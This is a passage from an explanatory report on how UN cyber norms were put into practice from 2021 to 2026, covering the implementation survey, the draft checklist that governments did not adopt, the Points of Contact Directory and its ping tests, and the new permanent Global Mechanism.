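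Officials also needed more detail than the norms gave them. In 2021 another group of experts added guidance on each norm. They explained, for example, that a state doesn't have to monitor everything on its networks but should take reasonable steps once it learns of an attack from its territory. The Council of Europe and the OECD have similarly moved from principles to guidance for AI.

From 2021 to 2025 the talks continued in a working group open to every UN member. Kastelic, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), counts more than 800 statements on rules and norms in its 11 sessions, but delegations did not agree on any new norms.

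Most of the governments that spoke wanted to carry out the existing norms first. Russia, Iran, Cuba and a few others wanted a binding treaty or additional norms. They argued that voluntary norms don't work, and Cuba and Iran added that too few countries had helped to write them. The complaint about participation is fair, since 20 governments drafted norms for 193, although the General Assembly then welcomed the result without a vote. Opponents of a treaty replied that the real problem was governments ignoring the existing norms. A government that ignores a norm might well ignore a treaty too, but it couldn't then claim that the rule was optional.

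### The survey and the checklist

In 2020, Argentina, Australia, Indonesia, Kenya, South Africa and others proposed that each government survey how far it had carried out the norms, according to the *Joint Proposal* (2020) published by Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT. UNIDIR then put a questionnaire online in which officials list the measures their country has taken and say where it lacks the capacity to do more. The method resembles UNESCO's AI assessments but doesn't use outside consultants or workshops. In UNIDIR's *National Survey of Implementation* (2022), all questions are optional, each government decides whether to publish its answers, and UNIDIR doesn't edit them.

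South Korea and Ghana told the working group that the survey had helped them make domestic policy. This is plausible, because a ministry filling in the form has to find out which agency is responsible for each task, and may find tasks that no agency is responsible for. But the survey is a poor check on how states treat each other, since no government will report that it attacked a neighbour's power grid. Russia has published a review of how well its national laws comply with the UN norms, but such a review could describe every law accurately and still omit everything Russian hackers do abroad.

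In 2023, governments asked for a more practical tool, a checklist of actions for each norm. The working group's chair, Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, wrote a draft, which governments attached to their 2024 report. In July 2025 they considered adopting the checklist with their final report but did not. Several states objected to using one checklist for countries with very different circumstances, according to Digital Watch's *UN global mechanism on cybersecurity*. Cuba and Iran had opposed the draft, and the US, Russia and Egypt had expressed reservations at various points.

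Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* reports that the voluntary checklist nevertheless had broad support. It failed because the working group decided by consensus, so a few objectors could block it. Governments that want a treaty have a reason to resist tools that make the voluntary norms look sufficient. A checklist also gives journalists and rivals an easy way to grade a government's performance.

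Governments promised to keep working on the draft "with a view to its finalization". A year later, a delegation was still suggesting it as a topic for discussion, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Ministries don't have to wait for a final version, because the draft is public. ASEAN's checklist, which far fewer countries had to agree on, is public too.

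### A directory of people to call

The working group had much more success with a less ambitious idea, the Global Intergovernmental Points of Contact Directory. Each country that joins names diplomatic and technical officials whom other governments can contact about a cyber incident.

Suppose a power company comes under attack from servers in a country that its government distrusts. The servers may belong to an ordinary business that criminals have hacked. If an official can reach the right person in the other country that night, that country can disconnect the servers, or at least say it is looking into them. If nobody answers, the first government may assume the other government was behind the attack and retaliate.

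Even this directory took over a decade to set up. Government experts first mentioned national contacts for this purpose in 2013 and proposed a directory in 2015, according to Dominioni's *Confidence-building measures* (2026). Governments agreed to create it in 2022, spent another year settling how it would work, and opened it on 9 May 2024 with 92 countries, or 48% of UN members. By July 2025 it had more than 115 countries, according to Digital Watch's *Opening of the session* (2025), or about 60% of members.

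The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which runs the directory, tests it with a "ping", an email asking every contact to reply within 24 hours. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber OEWG to host simulation exercise for states* reports that most states took part in the first test, in June 2024. That seems overstated, since fewer than half of UN members had named a contact when the directory opened a month earlier. In March 2025 the office, UNIDIR and the ITU ran the first simulation, in which contacts practised using the directory. In their final report, governments called for both kinds of test to continue regularly.

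A reply to a ping proves that an address works and that somebody reads the messages, but not that the person would pass on a warning about an attack by their own country's intelligence service. Argentina's delegate similarly said in July 2026 that the directory's success depends on both ping tests and states having enough confidence to use it when they need it, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

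Smaller countries raised more practical problems. Vanuatu's delegate pointed out that the same few officials have to run the UN directory, a separate network under the new cybercrime convention, and their regional channels. Australia asked governments to keep their requests proportionate to avoid overwhelming small states. In another United Nations transcript, Burkina Faso reported language and technical barriers.

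Hackers attacked Tonga's health system in 2025. At the July session, Tonga's delegate said that established relationships with partners had brought rapid help, and that Tonga, Australia and New Zealand later publicly named a culprit together. Tonga has had a national cyber response team since 2016, and its staff know their counterparts through a Pacific network. The delegate didn't credit the UN directory, and said that Tonga was still working to make its own entry complete and current. This supports the idea behind the directory, that people should know whom to call before a crisis, but it also suggests that a directory entry is a weak substitute for an existing working relationship.

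### Whether governments behaved differently

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the eleven norms, which Russia had helped to write. On the same day, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia has denied such accusations.

The situation does not seem to have improved since. Governments agreed in the United Nations' *OEWG 2021-2025 second annual progress report (APR)*, adopted by consensus in 2023, that cyber threats "have intensified and evolved significantly". In the final report two years later, they noted a "worrying increase" in states' covert information campaigns, as a commentary by the foundation ICT4Peace (2026) points out. These admissions are unusually strong evidence because every government had to accept the wording,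 including those that others accuse of such activity.

Governments also openly accuse others of breaking the norms. Kastelic lists Ukraine, the US and the EU, but also Russia and China, among those that cited operations in armed conflicts as examples. The norms have therefore given rivals a common vocabulary for their accusations. This may be useful, because an accused government has to deny the act instead of arguing that it is allowed.

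The norms may still have had an effect, since attacks might have increased even faster without them. Researchers can't check this against a comparison group, as they might for a G7 pledge, because the norms cover every country.

They could compare targets instead. One of the norms is that states should not attack the emergency teams that respond to cyber incidents. If hackers working for states left those teams alone but increasingly attacked similar technical bodies that no norm mentions, that would be a sign of restraint. But the states might have another reason to spare the teams, such as needing their help one day.

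On the available record, the norms probably did little to restrain the most active states. The guidance, the survey and the checklist were unlikely to change that, because a government that attacks other countries' hospitals already knows the norm. These tools can still help a government that wants to protect its own hospitals and doesn't know where to begin.

### Why officials used some outputs and not others

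The directory requires less of governments than the checklist does, which is a large part of why it exists. Dominioni thinks it mattered that the chair and governments focused on something feasible from the start. Governments gave little support to early proposals for ping tests and exercises on their own, but later accepted them as ways to make the directory work. They resisted anything that seemed intrusive, such as disclosing their cyber capabilities or creating an international council to decide who was behind an attack. They couldn't even agree to write a shared glossary, which some delegations expected to be a waste of time.

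The directory also makes a named official responsible for answering the UN's test emails, which takes a minute and requires no opinion on international law. Because the UN office repeats the test, it can find out that someone has changed jobs before another government needs to reach them in an emergency. By contrast, a ministry can put off the voluntary survey every year without anyone following up.

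A permanent secretariat matters because someone has to keep the contact directory up to date. UNIDIR (2023) studied other international contact directories and recommended that their secretariats regularly ask countries for updates, because contact details go out of date. The Office for Disarmament Affairs could keep doing this after the working group ended in 2025, since it doesn't depend on any one round of talks. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) has survived for 20 years with a similar arrangement, and its national forums have local organisers who would have to explain a cancelled meeting to people they know. Most of the NETmundial items that got done were ones that an existing organisation could take on.

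The working group's permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, began work in 2026 with the same office as its secretariat. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* argues that permanence "resolves less than it promises", because governments are still divided over whether the existing norms are enough.

Making the UN talks permanent hasn't settled who pays for training and technical help, either. The working group left a proposed UN fund for this unresolved, and many developing countries pressed the new body to get it running, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. For a country like Vanuatu, which wholeheartedly supports the directory, the most useful next step might be money to train one more person to handle the requests that come through it.
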